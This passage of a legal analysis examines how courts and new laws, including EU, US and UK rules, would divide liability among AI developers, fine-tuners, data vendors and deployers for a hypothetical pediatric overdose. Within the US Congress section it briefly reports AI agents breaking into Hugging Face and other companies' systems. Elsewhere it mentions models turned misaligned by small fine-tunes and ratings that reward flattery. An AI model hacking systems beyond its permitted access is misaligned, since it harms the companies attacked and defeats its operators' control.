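Defendants can also try to assign fault to someone outside the lawsuit. Texas lets them name a responsible third party without making that party a defendant. Under several liability, the child loses $30,000 for each percentage point of fault that the jury assigns to an absent party. The risk is greatest with planted data, since a jury might assign 90 percent to an anonymous attacker whom nobody will find. In *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), a violent psychiatric patient had beaten a nurse, and the psychiatrist had carelessly failed to protect her. Tennessee's highest court did not let the psychiatrist reduce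 his share by blaming the patient, because the attack was the risk he should have guarded against. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that should have screened for tampering, but states disagree on this point.

### Contribution, indemnity and settlement

A defendant that has paid more than its share can seek contribution, which is partial repayment from others who are liable for the same injury. The developer in the middle row uses contribution to recover $1.35 million of the $3 million it paid. It still bears its own $600,000 and the $1.05 million that the insolvent companies owed.

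Indemnity moves the whole loss instead of part of it, and can arise by law as well as by contract. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018) warns that people often confuse indemnity with contribution. Statutes govern contribution in most states, whereas indemnity comes from judge-made law and isn't available to someone who paid voluntarily. A developer that compensated the family out of goodwill, without being liable, might therefore be unable to recover the money from the vendor.

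Some states have added indemnity statutes for sellers. Arizona's statute requires manufacturers to cover the losses of those who sell their products, which the lawyer Craig Logsdon calls "an even better deal than comparative fault". It excludes sellers that knew of the defect or whose unauthorized changes were a substantial cause of the accident. A company that resold the dosing tool unchanged might qualify if the tool counts as a product. A fine-tuner that retrained the base model against the developer's instructions probably would not.

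A settlement before trial complicates the division. Suppose all the defendants are solvent and the clinic settles for $500,000, but the jury later puts the clinic's share at 35 percent. Some states subtract the dollars paid, so the other defendants owe $2.5 million and the child receives $3 million in total. Other states subtract the clinic's percentage, so the other defendants owe $1.95 million and the child receives $2.45 million. Under the second rule, a family that settles with one defendant for less than that defendant's share can't recover the difference from the rest.

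### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided responsibility between a driver and the maker of his car's driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

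The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers better and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone had caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and Tesla said no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

In August 2025 the federal jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million and found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, which Insurance Journal (2026) breaks down into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled, so he was not a defendant at the trial. Florida generally applies several liability, so Tesla did not have to cover his share, about $86 million. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could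 have owed McGee's share too, less a credit for his settlement.

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Florida caps most punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Tesla argues that the cap should be calculated from its 33 percent share of the compensatory damages, which would limit the punitive award to about $128 million. If the cap were calculated from the victims' full losses, it would be $387 million, well above the award.

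Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the cap to Tesla's share, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that such verdicts will discourage manufacturers from adding new safety features. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

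The verdict shows that a jury can blame the person using a system for most of an accident and still make the system's maker pay a large sum. The victims' status as bystanders mattered. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that a driver who was 67 percent responsible for his own injuries would collect nothing in most states. The child in the dosing case is like the bystanders, because nobody can blame the child for the dose. The percentages are a poor guide to other cases, because the jurors divided fault only between Tesla and McGee and did not have to split Tesla's third among the suppliers of its software or data.

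### Hilbert's layers of intention

Hilbert compares the parties more systematically by separating an AI system into five layers: its chosen objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and supervision after release. At each layer, he would determine who made the decision, whether it foreseeably caused the harm, and what share of responsibility follows. A party would bear a larger share the more specifically it intended the output.

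He explains this with dice. Someone who makes a one-sided die chooses the result, while someone who makes a fair six-sided die chooses only the range of possible results. The second maker's responsibility for a harmful roll depends on whether they should have foreseen it. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, weighted by its developer through training.

Nobody in the dosing case intended the tenfold dose, so Hilbert's scheme falls back on what each party knew or should have known, which is ordinary negligence. The scheme can still help a jury rank the parties. The clinic chose to use the tool for children and the fine-tuner built it for dosing, so their decisions were more specific than the developer's decision to train a general-purpose model.

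A ranking doesn't determine percentages, though. Suppose the jury ranks the clinic first, followed by the fine-tuner, the developer, the vendor and the labeling firm. Shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent fit that order, but so do 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4. The developer's share is $600,000 in the first case and $300,000 in the second. In a state with a threshold of half, the second set would also make the clinic liable for the entire award.

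Hilbert would divide the damages by "standard comparative fault principles", with joint and several liability when nobody can separate the contributions. He doesn't claim to produce exact numbers. He lists the multi-company supply chain as a gap in existing law. One model he suggests for closing it is the federal Superfund law on toxic cleanups, which requires a company that wants to pay only part of the cost to justify the division.

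Courts have accepted rough arithmetic under that law. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld a 9 percent share for railroads that had leased land to a polluting chemical distributor. The trial judge had multiplied the railroads' share of the site (19 percent), the share of the time they had leased it out (45 percent) and the share of the pollution that came from chemicals spilled on their land (about two-thirds). He raised the result, about 6 percent, by half to allow for error. A similar calculation for training data might use the number of records, but that is a poor measure of each vendor's share of the risk. Hilbert also warns against simply multiplying probabilities across layers, because each layer shapes the next. His suggestion about the burden of proof is more useful, since the companies, not the child, have the training records.

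### Whether attribution scores could be legal shares

Data attribution methods produce numerical scores, so a defendant might ask the jury to adopt them as percentages of fault. Even perfectly accurate scores would be the wrong quantity, because they measure how much data affected an output rather than how badly each defendant behaved. Suppose one vendor's records account for 80 percent of the measured influence on a wrong answer and another's for 20 percent. If the first vendor checked its records with great care and the second checked nothing, a negligence jury should assign the first vendor no fault.

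The scores also leave out everyone who contributed no data. A clinic that ignored reports of wrong doses would score zero, as would a fine-tuner's failure to test the tool. Scores can be negative when a record made the wrong answer less likely, but no defendant can have a negative share of fault.

Causal contributions don't always add up to 100 percent either. Suppose care by any one of the five parties would have prevented the child's injury. Each party's carelessness then contributed 100 percent of the harm, for a total of 500 percent. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory that some attribution methods use, makes the shares add up to 100 percent by averaging each party's added effect over every order in which the parties could be added. Here it gives each party 20 percent. That division is mathematically fair, but it assigns the same share to an honest labeling mistake as to a decision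 to ignore a known danger.

Experiments on whole datasets could still help a jury compare similar defendants. Suppose two vendors were equally careless. On their own, the first vendor's records add 3 wrong doses per 1,000 answers and the second's add 1, but together they add 10. Much of the harm comes from the combination, so an expert could average what each vendor adds when its records go in first and when they go in second. The first vendor adds 3 or 9, for an average of 6, and the second adds 1 or 7, for an average of 4. Their shares are then 60 and 40 percent, rather than the 75 and 25 percent suggested by the separate effects. The expert could properly present the 60 and 40 percent figures as evidence of how strongly each vendor's conduct was connected to the injury. The jury could still assign more to the second vendor if that vendor had known about the errors and the first had not.

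## Statutes and proposals that change the rules

Courts divide damages by percentage only after deciding who is liable, which is usually the harder question under American common law. Legislators have begun to change these rules. The European Union has gone furthest, with a product liability law that lets a victim collect the whole award from one company and lowers the burden of proof in technically complex cases. American lawmakers have introduced many bills but enacted few, and the UK is still reviewing its law.

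### What counts as a product in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law that still governs older products. A victim must prove that a product lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect and that this caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so neither the airline passenger in *Moffatt* nor the job applicants in *Mobley* could have used it.

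The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it online, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. American states are still divided over whether software is a product. However, the introductory recitals that guide the directive's interpretation exclude information and the contents of digital files, such as e-books.

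The exclusion follows a 2021 decision of the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The fine-tuner in the dosing case would cite this decision, because its tool also gave bad health advice. The family could answer that the newspaper printed exactly what its author wrote, whereas the tool is software that worked out the wrong dose itself. That answer seems right for a tool built to give doses, but less certain for a general chatbot that repeats an outdated web page.

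A dataset looks much more like information. The family's best argument is that the dataset is a component, which the directive defines to include "any item, whether tangible or intangible" that someone integrates into a product. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the product. A data vendor could reply that records are the contents of digital files, and that a developer uses them to make a model without integrating them into it. But the directive also covers raw materials, which factories use up too. One recital requires a component to be a product in its own right when someone adds it outside the manufacturer's control, which suggests that components added within that control need not be products. Both readings are reasonable, and the choice between them determines whether the directive covers data vendors.

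The vendor faces a much greater risk of liability if it supplies data continuously. The directive treats a digital service as a component, called a "related service", if the product can't perform one of its functions without it, and gives the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. If the clinic's tool looked up each dose in a vendor's online database, the database would be a related service, and the vendor could be liable for a wrong entry. A vendor that sold the same wrong entry once, for training, might not be. This difference is hard to justify as policy, because an error in training data is more difficult to find and correct.

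Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. A hobbyist who publishes a model would therefore be exempt, but a fine-tuner that sells a dosing tool based on that model would be liable. A firm that gives a model away to promote its other services is still acting commercially, so it isn't exempt. The same applies to a firm that collects personal data in exchange for the model, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The exemption is also meant for software that anyone may use, change and redistribute, which some licenses for published model weights don't allow.

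### Disclosure and presumptions

The victim must still prove a defect, the damage and the connection between them. But once the claim is plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The order can require the defendant to compile new documents that explain its records. Courts protect trade secrets through measures such as redacted transcripts or restricted hearings, so a developer couldn't withhold its training files just by calling them confidential. If a defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

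Broad disclosure is routine for American plaintiffs but a large change in many European countries. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a family that sued only the fine-tuner could not use the directive to get the labeling instructions from the vendor.

A court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals' example of such a malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A tenfold dose is a borderline case, as it was under Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction inference.

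Once the victim establishes a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with it. Poisoning is a typical result of a tool recommending overdoses, so the family would have little trouble meeting this condition.

A further presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the claimant, even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The recitals mention machine learning, and cases in which the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to give reasons why proof is excessively difficult but doesn't have to prove the difficulty. National courts often demand a high degree of probability, so "likely" is a lower standard, though the directive doesn't put a number on it. Defendants can rebut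 all of these presumptions.

These rules help most against the company that made the finished tool. If the faulty records raised the rate of tenfold doses only from 2 to 3 in 1,000, the family would probably lose an American negligence suit over the records. In a European claim against the fine-tuner, the origin of the error is irrelevant, because if a rate of 3 tenfold doses in 1,000 makes the tool defective, it does so whatever the cause.

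To succeed against the vendor, the family would instead have to show that the dataset was defective, that it made the tool defective, and that the tool hurt the child. The directive's presumptions concern the defect in a product and the link between that defect and the damage. They do not expressly cover the middle step, from a defective component to a defective product, which experts find hardest to prove for training data. A court might extend the presumptions to that step because the same reasoning applies, but the vendor could object that the text does not cover it.

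### Defenses, updates and other people's acts

Under the directive, the maker of a component is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product came from that product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. This resembles the American component supplier rule, with the burden of proof on the supplier. If the directive covers data at all, the defense would protect a vendor whose accurate photographs of pale skin were used to build a melanoma test for people of every skin tone. It would also protect a labeling firm that wrote milliliters because its client told it to, but not one that wrote the wrong unit by mistake.

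The development-risk defense excuses a company if nobody could have discovered the defect when the company put the product on the market or while it still controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company knew, which is stricter than the American rule for constructive notice. The defense fails easily for wrong units, because anyone with the hospital's files could find them. Papers on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning appeared before the directive began to apply, so a company can't call those effects unknown to science. It could still argue that no available test would have found the problem in its model. The fish-recipe experiments, in which a damaged model passed the standard questions, make that argument plausible in some cases.

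National laws differ on this defense. An overview by the law firm Covington (2025), updated in August 2026, lists Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden among the countries keeping it, some with exceptions. Finland's draft leaves it out, so a developer could owe damages in Finland for a flaw that would be excused in Sweden.

Under the directive, a manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. For software it often can't, because it remains responsible for defects in updates it controls and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs its model on its own servers clearly can. It is less clear whether a developer keeps control after publishing a model's weights, since it can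 release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody predicted what the model would do. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

A product counts as new after a large enough change, whether from an update or from an AI system's continued learning. This restarts the ten-year period after which claims expire. It could also bring an older model under the new law if its developer substantially retrains it after the starting date.

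The EU rule on third parties departs furthest from American law. If a defect and someone else's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product, and an attacker who plants false doses on the web is a similar case. The nurse's oversight would not reduce the fine-tuner's liability either. In *Benavides*, the jury found the driver 67 percent responsible, so Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages. Under the EU rule, Tesla would have owed the bystanders the full amount if the jury had found the car defective.

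A court can reduce the award for the victim's own fault, or the fault of someone for whom the victim is responsible. A child isn't responsible for a parent, so under the text a manufacturer gets no reduction if the child's mother, using the tool at home, should have noticed the error. Causation is still required, so a court might treat a nurse who knowingly gave the overdose as its only cause.

### The dosing case under the directive

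The fine-tuner is the easiest defendant to hold liable. It made the dosing tool and sold it under its own name, so it is liable for any defect in the tool, including one that came from the base model. It might argue instead that it modified another company's product, because a modifier avoids liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part it didn't affect. But fine-tuning rarely leaves any part unaffected. Even when the original weights stay frozen and the fine-tuner trains only a small add-on, every answer depends on both.

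The base-model developer is liable if its own model was defective. It would argue that a general-purpose model isn't a dosing tool and that the fine-tuner's design caused the problem. The family could point out that people foreseeably ask such models about medicine, and that under the recitals a warning can't make a defective product safe. If the developer is outside the EU, the family can also sue its importer or authorized representative in the EU.

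The vendor is liable only if a court treats the dataset as a component, or perhaps as a product. It couldn't avoid liability by blaming the labeling firm, because a company that has a product made for it also counts as a manufacturer. The labeling firm would argue that it sold a service, which the directive doesn't cover unless the finished product needs the service to function.

The directive doesn't cover the clinic if it only used the tool, so the family would have to sue it under national negligence or contract law. If the clinic trained the tool itself, the directive does apply, because it also treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. American product liability law usually doesn't cover such a company.

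The child can recover the full $3 million from any liable company, which can then seek reimbursement from the other liable companies under national law. Contracts can't limit what the child receives, but they can affect how the companies divide the payment. If the directive doesn't cover the vendor, the developer's claim against the vendor might depend entirely on their contract, including any liability cap. The directive also allows a small software maker to agree in advance with a manufacturer that the manufacturer won't seek reimbursement from it. That provision mentions only software, so a small data vendor couldn't be sure it applied.

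### Which countries have adopted the directive

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a correction to the original text makes the new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 8, one day earlier than the text first stated. By August, Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

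Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Bundestag passed its law on October 8 and the government published it on October 27. Austria had only a ministry draft on December 4, five days before the deadline.

The directive generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own, but their drafts differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain. The courts will have to decide whether they may do this.

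A country that misses the deadline for implementing an EU directive can hurt victims, because a directive doesn't ordinarily let one private party sue another until national law implements it. Victims in that country would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. Victims might also have a claim against the state for the delay.

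### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover claims that someone was careless, such as a claim against the clinic. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive for those claims in September 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Under the proposal, the victim would still have had to prove fault but would have had help proving causation. A court would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output if the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and the output had led to the damage. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption. For systems that EU law classifies as high-risk, courts could also have ordered companies to disclose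 evidence, and would have presumed that a company that refused had breached its duty.

Under one provision, the relevant breaches by the provider of a high-risk system that learns from data included training it on data that did not meet the quality standards of the EU's AI Act. A family that proved the dosing records fell short of those standards would therefore have needed to show only that the records were reasonably likely to have influenced the answer. That is much less than an expert has to show when retraining a model with and without the records.

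The withdrawal leaves negligence claims to the separate laws of 27 countries. It matters most for claims against deployers, who usually escape product liability, and for discrimination claims, which the remaining directive does not cover. It matters less for a child injured by a defective tool, who can sue the maker without proving fault.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The AI Act is a safety law and gives injured people no right to damages. It still affects their claims, because breaking one of its mandatory safety requirements can lead a court to presume that a product was defective. The Act places most of these requirements on the "provider", so it matters which company that is.

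The EU AI Act has two separate rules for deciding whether a fine-tuner is a provider, and the first concerns systems. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Software that guides treatment usually counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess, which makes an AI version high-risk. The fine-tuner in the dosing case would therefore be a provider however little training it did, and the Act would require its training data to be relevant, representative and "to the best extent possible" free of errors. The original provider of a converted system must generally share information and technical access with the new provider, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

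These duties will take time to matter in court. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the start to as late as August 2028.

The second rule concerns general-purpose models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power grows roughly with the size of the model and the amount of text. If the original developer used 15 trillion words and word fragments, a fine-tuner that trained the whole model would reach the threshold at about 5 trillion. A medical fine-tuner might use 100 million, or 0.0007 percent of the original amount.

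The one-third threshold is convenient for allocating paperwork, but it would be a poor guide to who caused an injury, because even a small modification can change a model's behavior across many subjects. Betley and colleagues did this with only 6,000 examples. A court applying the Product Liability Directive doesn't have to use the threshold for a finished tool, and it should look at how the modification changed the risk.

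The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A family could use the summary to learn which large sources a developer relied on, but not to find a mislabeled record.

### Liability bills in the US Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. Developers would be liable for failing to use reasonable care in design, failing to give adequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

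Under the bill, a deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. The clinic in the dosing case did neither, so the federal claim would mainly be against the companies that built the tool. The fine-tuner would almost certainly count as a developer. A vendor that only sold records could argue that it neither designed nor produced an AI system. The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability and let states keep stronger protections.

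Hawley returned to the subject after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes him summarizing his view at a hearing on September 30, 2026, as "if you break it, you pay for it". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his new bill, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would confirm that criminal hacking laws apply to both. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the next day that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the bill.

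Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, since it usually requires that the defendant knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The new bill would not help the family in the dosing case, where nobody hacked anything or knew about the units. It might reach a developer that kept testing an agent after the agent had broken into other companies' systems. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that state tort law could already provide some accountability, but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

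Other proposals that month dealt with supervision more than compensation. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. They called this a "duty of care", a term from negligence law, but a duty to satisfy an official doesn't by itself let an injured person sue. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also pressed for a vote on their bill for federal testing of advanced AI.

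Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers of AI tools used by licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A developer would be immune from civil liability for the tool's errors if it published and kept up to date specified documentation about the model and its limits. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

In the dosing case, if a nurse counts as one of the bill's professionals, the fine-tuner could publish the model's error rate, list pediatric doses as a known weakness, and leave the family to sue the clinic. The argument for the bill is that documentation helps professionals check answers, but it doesn't make a tired nurse notice a tenfold error. It would also be strange to excuse a developer for a dosing fault that it could have found by testing the model on a few hundred questions.

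All of these bills are still proposals. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

### State laws and proposals

A California statute, AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The developer in the dosing case therefore can't present its own model as a superseding cause.

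AB 316 creates no new liability, and it expressly preserves other defenses and evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen how the model would generalize from its data, or that the data vendor was mostly to blame. Courts would probably have rejected the defense that the statute bars anyway, so its main effect is to spare plaintiffs from having to argue the point. The statute doesn't mention data vendors, but they would gain little from blaming software they didn't make.

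AB 2013, another California law that took effect the same day, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets and a description of the types of labels. The summary could tell the family which vendor to investigate. The law might also support shifting the burden of proof to a developer that kept no record of its sources, by analogy with the motel that had no lifeguard. However, it requires only a high-level summary, so a developer could comply fully without keeping the individual records an expert needs.

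Some state legislators have proposed strict liability. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025, S 358, would make developers liable for injuries to people who weren't using the AI if the system did something that would be a tort if a person did it. The bill fits the child's case well because the nurse was the user. The family would compare the tool's conduct with a careful human's and wouldn't have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. A Senate committee held the bill for further study that year, which in Rhode Island usually ends a bill's progress for the session.

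As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have allowed private organizations, licensed by the state, to certify AI models, and given the developer of a certified model a defense in personal injury suits. It did not pass that year. Whether such a safe harbor is reasonable depends on what the certifier checks. A certifier that relied on standard safety questions would learn almost nothing about the units in children's dosing records. Texas has enacted a narrower safe harbor for companies that follow a recognized framework for managing AI risk. It applies to penalties sought by the state's attorney general and doesn't affect an injured person's negligence claim.

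On September 8, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called for legislation to penalize companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes (Perry, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, 2026). It would cover companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings (WUWF, *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). The proposed penalties include large fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state.

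"Practical control" is a sensible test for a chain with many companies. A base-model developer that runs its own chatbot has practical control, while a vendor that sold some of the training text doesn't. A developer that published its weights controlled the training but not the deployment, and the final wording would have to address that case. The proposal is much closer to criminal law than to tort. Victims would be paid through a case brought by the state, which a family couldn't start itself. The proposal was not yet law when Uthmeier announced it, and the legislature's next regular session begins in March 2027.

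### Federal preemption

Congress could override any of these state laws, as well as the common law that decides most injury cases. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome state AI laws and stop states from penalizing developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. Florida's proposal would impose such penalties.

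An executive order can't repeal a state's tort law. Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can displace that law. States were still suing AI companies under their own laws in November 2026, when California sued OpenAI.

A court might read a law that barred states from "regulating AI development" as leaving ordinary negligence suits alone, or it might decide that a damages award for careless training is a form of regulation. American courts have disagreed about similar language in statutes on drugs, medical devices and cars. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal claim. If Congress instead displaced state claims without creating a federal one, the family in the dosing case could lose its claims against the developer and be able to sue only the clinic.

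### Law reform in the US and the UK

The American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University. The project will produce a set of Principles, the form the Institute uses when there is too little settled law to restate. Courts will therefore have more freedom to ignore it than a well-established Restatement rule. The Institute's drafts become official only after its Council and members approve them. The project could influence the law on training data because no court has ruled on most of the questions, and judges have often adopted the Institute's solutions in that situation, as Tennessee did with the component supplier rule.

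In July 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI and the law. The paper described how opaque and autonomous systems could leave a victim with nobody to hold liable. It raised the radical possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, but made no proposals. The Commission has also begun a separate review of product liability. The current UK statute, from 1987, defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether software on its own qualifies.

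The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that clarifies how existing English law applies to new technology, published a draft statement on AI harms for consultation in January 2026. The draft starts from the position that an AI system has no legal personality, so liability must fall on people or companies under ordinary principles such as negligence. Such statements aren't binding, though courts have relied on the group's earlier work on digital assets. They also can't create new rules, such as a presumption of causation.

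Parliament has already solved the problem of several possible defendants for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 statute, the car's insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible, so the victim doesn't need to know whether the fault lay in a sensor, the software or the data. The approach depends on insurance being compulsory, as it is for cars but generally not for dosing tools.

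Northern Ireland will differ from the rest of the UK. CMS's *Transposition Time* explains that post-Brexit arrangements require Northern Ireland to implement the EU directive by the same December deadline. A child injured in Belfast by a tool sold after that date could have a claim without proving fault, but one injured by the same tool in Liverpool might have to prove negligence.

### The rules compared

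| Rule | Who is liable | What the victim must prove | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive (applies to products sold after December 8, 2026) | Makers of the product and its components, substantial modifiers, importers | Defect, damage and causal link, with presumptions; no fault | Deployers that only use the product, non-commercial open-source developers, possibly data vendors |
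| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Anyone at fault | Fault, its likely influence on the output, and harm from the output | Companies that took proper care |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse the system | Careless design, poor warnings, a broken promise or a dangerous defect, plus causation | Deployers that use the system as intended, probably data vendors |
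| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Developers and users of AI agents | Reckless design or deployment that led to the damage | Companies that were only careless |
| RISE Act (bill) | Professionals, and developers that don't qualify for immunity | The ordinary elements, plus recklessness or misconduct to defeat immunity | Developers that publish the required documentation |
| California's AB 316 (in force) | The same parties as before | The same elements as before | The same parties as before, but nobody by blaming the AI's autonomy |
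| Rhode Island's S 358 (bill) | Developers | Conduct that would be a tort if a person did it, plus causation | Developers whose systems met the human standard of care |
| Florida's chatbot proposal | Companies with practical control of a chatbot | The state brings the case and must connect the chatbot to a crime | Companies without practical control, such as most data vendors |
| English negligence law | Any careless party that owed a duty | Duty, carelessness, causation and foreseeable damage | Companies that took reasonable care |

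## How each allocation affects safety work

Liability rules determine who pays after a child is hurt. They also give a company that expects to pay for an injury a reason to prevent it. That reason can be weak if the company expects to pay only a small part of the loss, or if it couldn't afford to pay.

### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

Under the Hand formula, a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm. A company that expected to pay for all the harm would make the same comparison in its own interest.

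Suppose fifty clinics use the dosing tool, and the mislabeled records create a 20 percent chance that one patient suffers a $3 million injury. The expected harm is $600,000. Several parties could remove the risk by checking the units, but the cost of checking would vary widely among them.

| Party | Cost | What the check involves |
|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | $40,000 | Comparing the labels with the hospital's files |
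| Fine-tuner | $90,000 | Testing the tool's doses against a reference and retraining it |
| Base-model developer | $150,000 | Finding the dosing records among its other data and correcting them |
| Fifty clinics | $1 million in total | Testing the same tool fifty times, at $20,000 each |

Any one company's check, whether by the vendor, the fine-tuner or the developer, costs less than $600,000 and would be worth doing if nobody else did one. But a second check adds nothing once one company has fixed the error. Guido Calabresi, who later wrote the *Zuchowicz* opinion, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, which here is the vendor. The clinics are the worst choice because each faces only $12,000 of the expected harm and would have to spend $20,000 to prevent it.

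Which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost depends on the type of fault. It is the developer when a melanoma test lacks photographs of dark skin, or when ratings reward flattery.

### When a share is too small

If the law makes the vendor strictly liable for 5 percent of any damages, its expected liability is $30,000, so it saves money by skipping the $40,000 check. The vendor would have a financial reason to run the check only if its share were more than 6.7 percent.

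The other parties might not check either. If the fine-tuner's share is 14 percent, the developer's 24 percent and the clinics' 57 percent, they expect to pay $84,000, $144,000 and $342,000 respectively. Each amount is less than that party's cost of checking. Nobody checks, so the expected harm of $600,000 remains, even though one company could have prevented it for $40,000.

Negligence can avoid this. If reasonable care required only the vendor to check, the other parties have done nothing wrong and owe nothing. The vendor then faces the whole $600,000 if it skips the check, so it has a strong reason to spend the $40,000. This result comes from economic models of accidents with several wrongdoers, notably those of William Landes and Richard Posner (1980) and Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz (1989).

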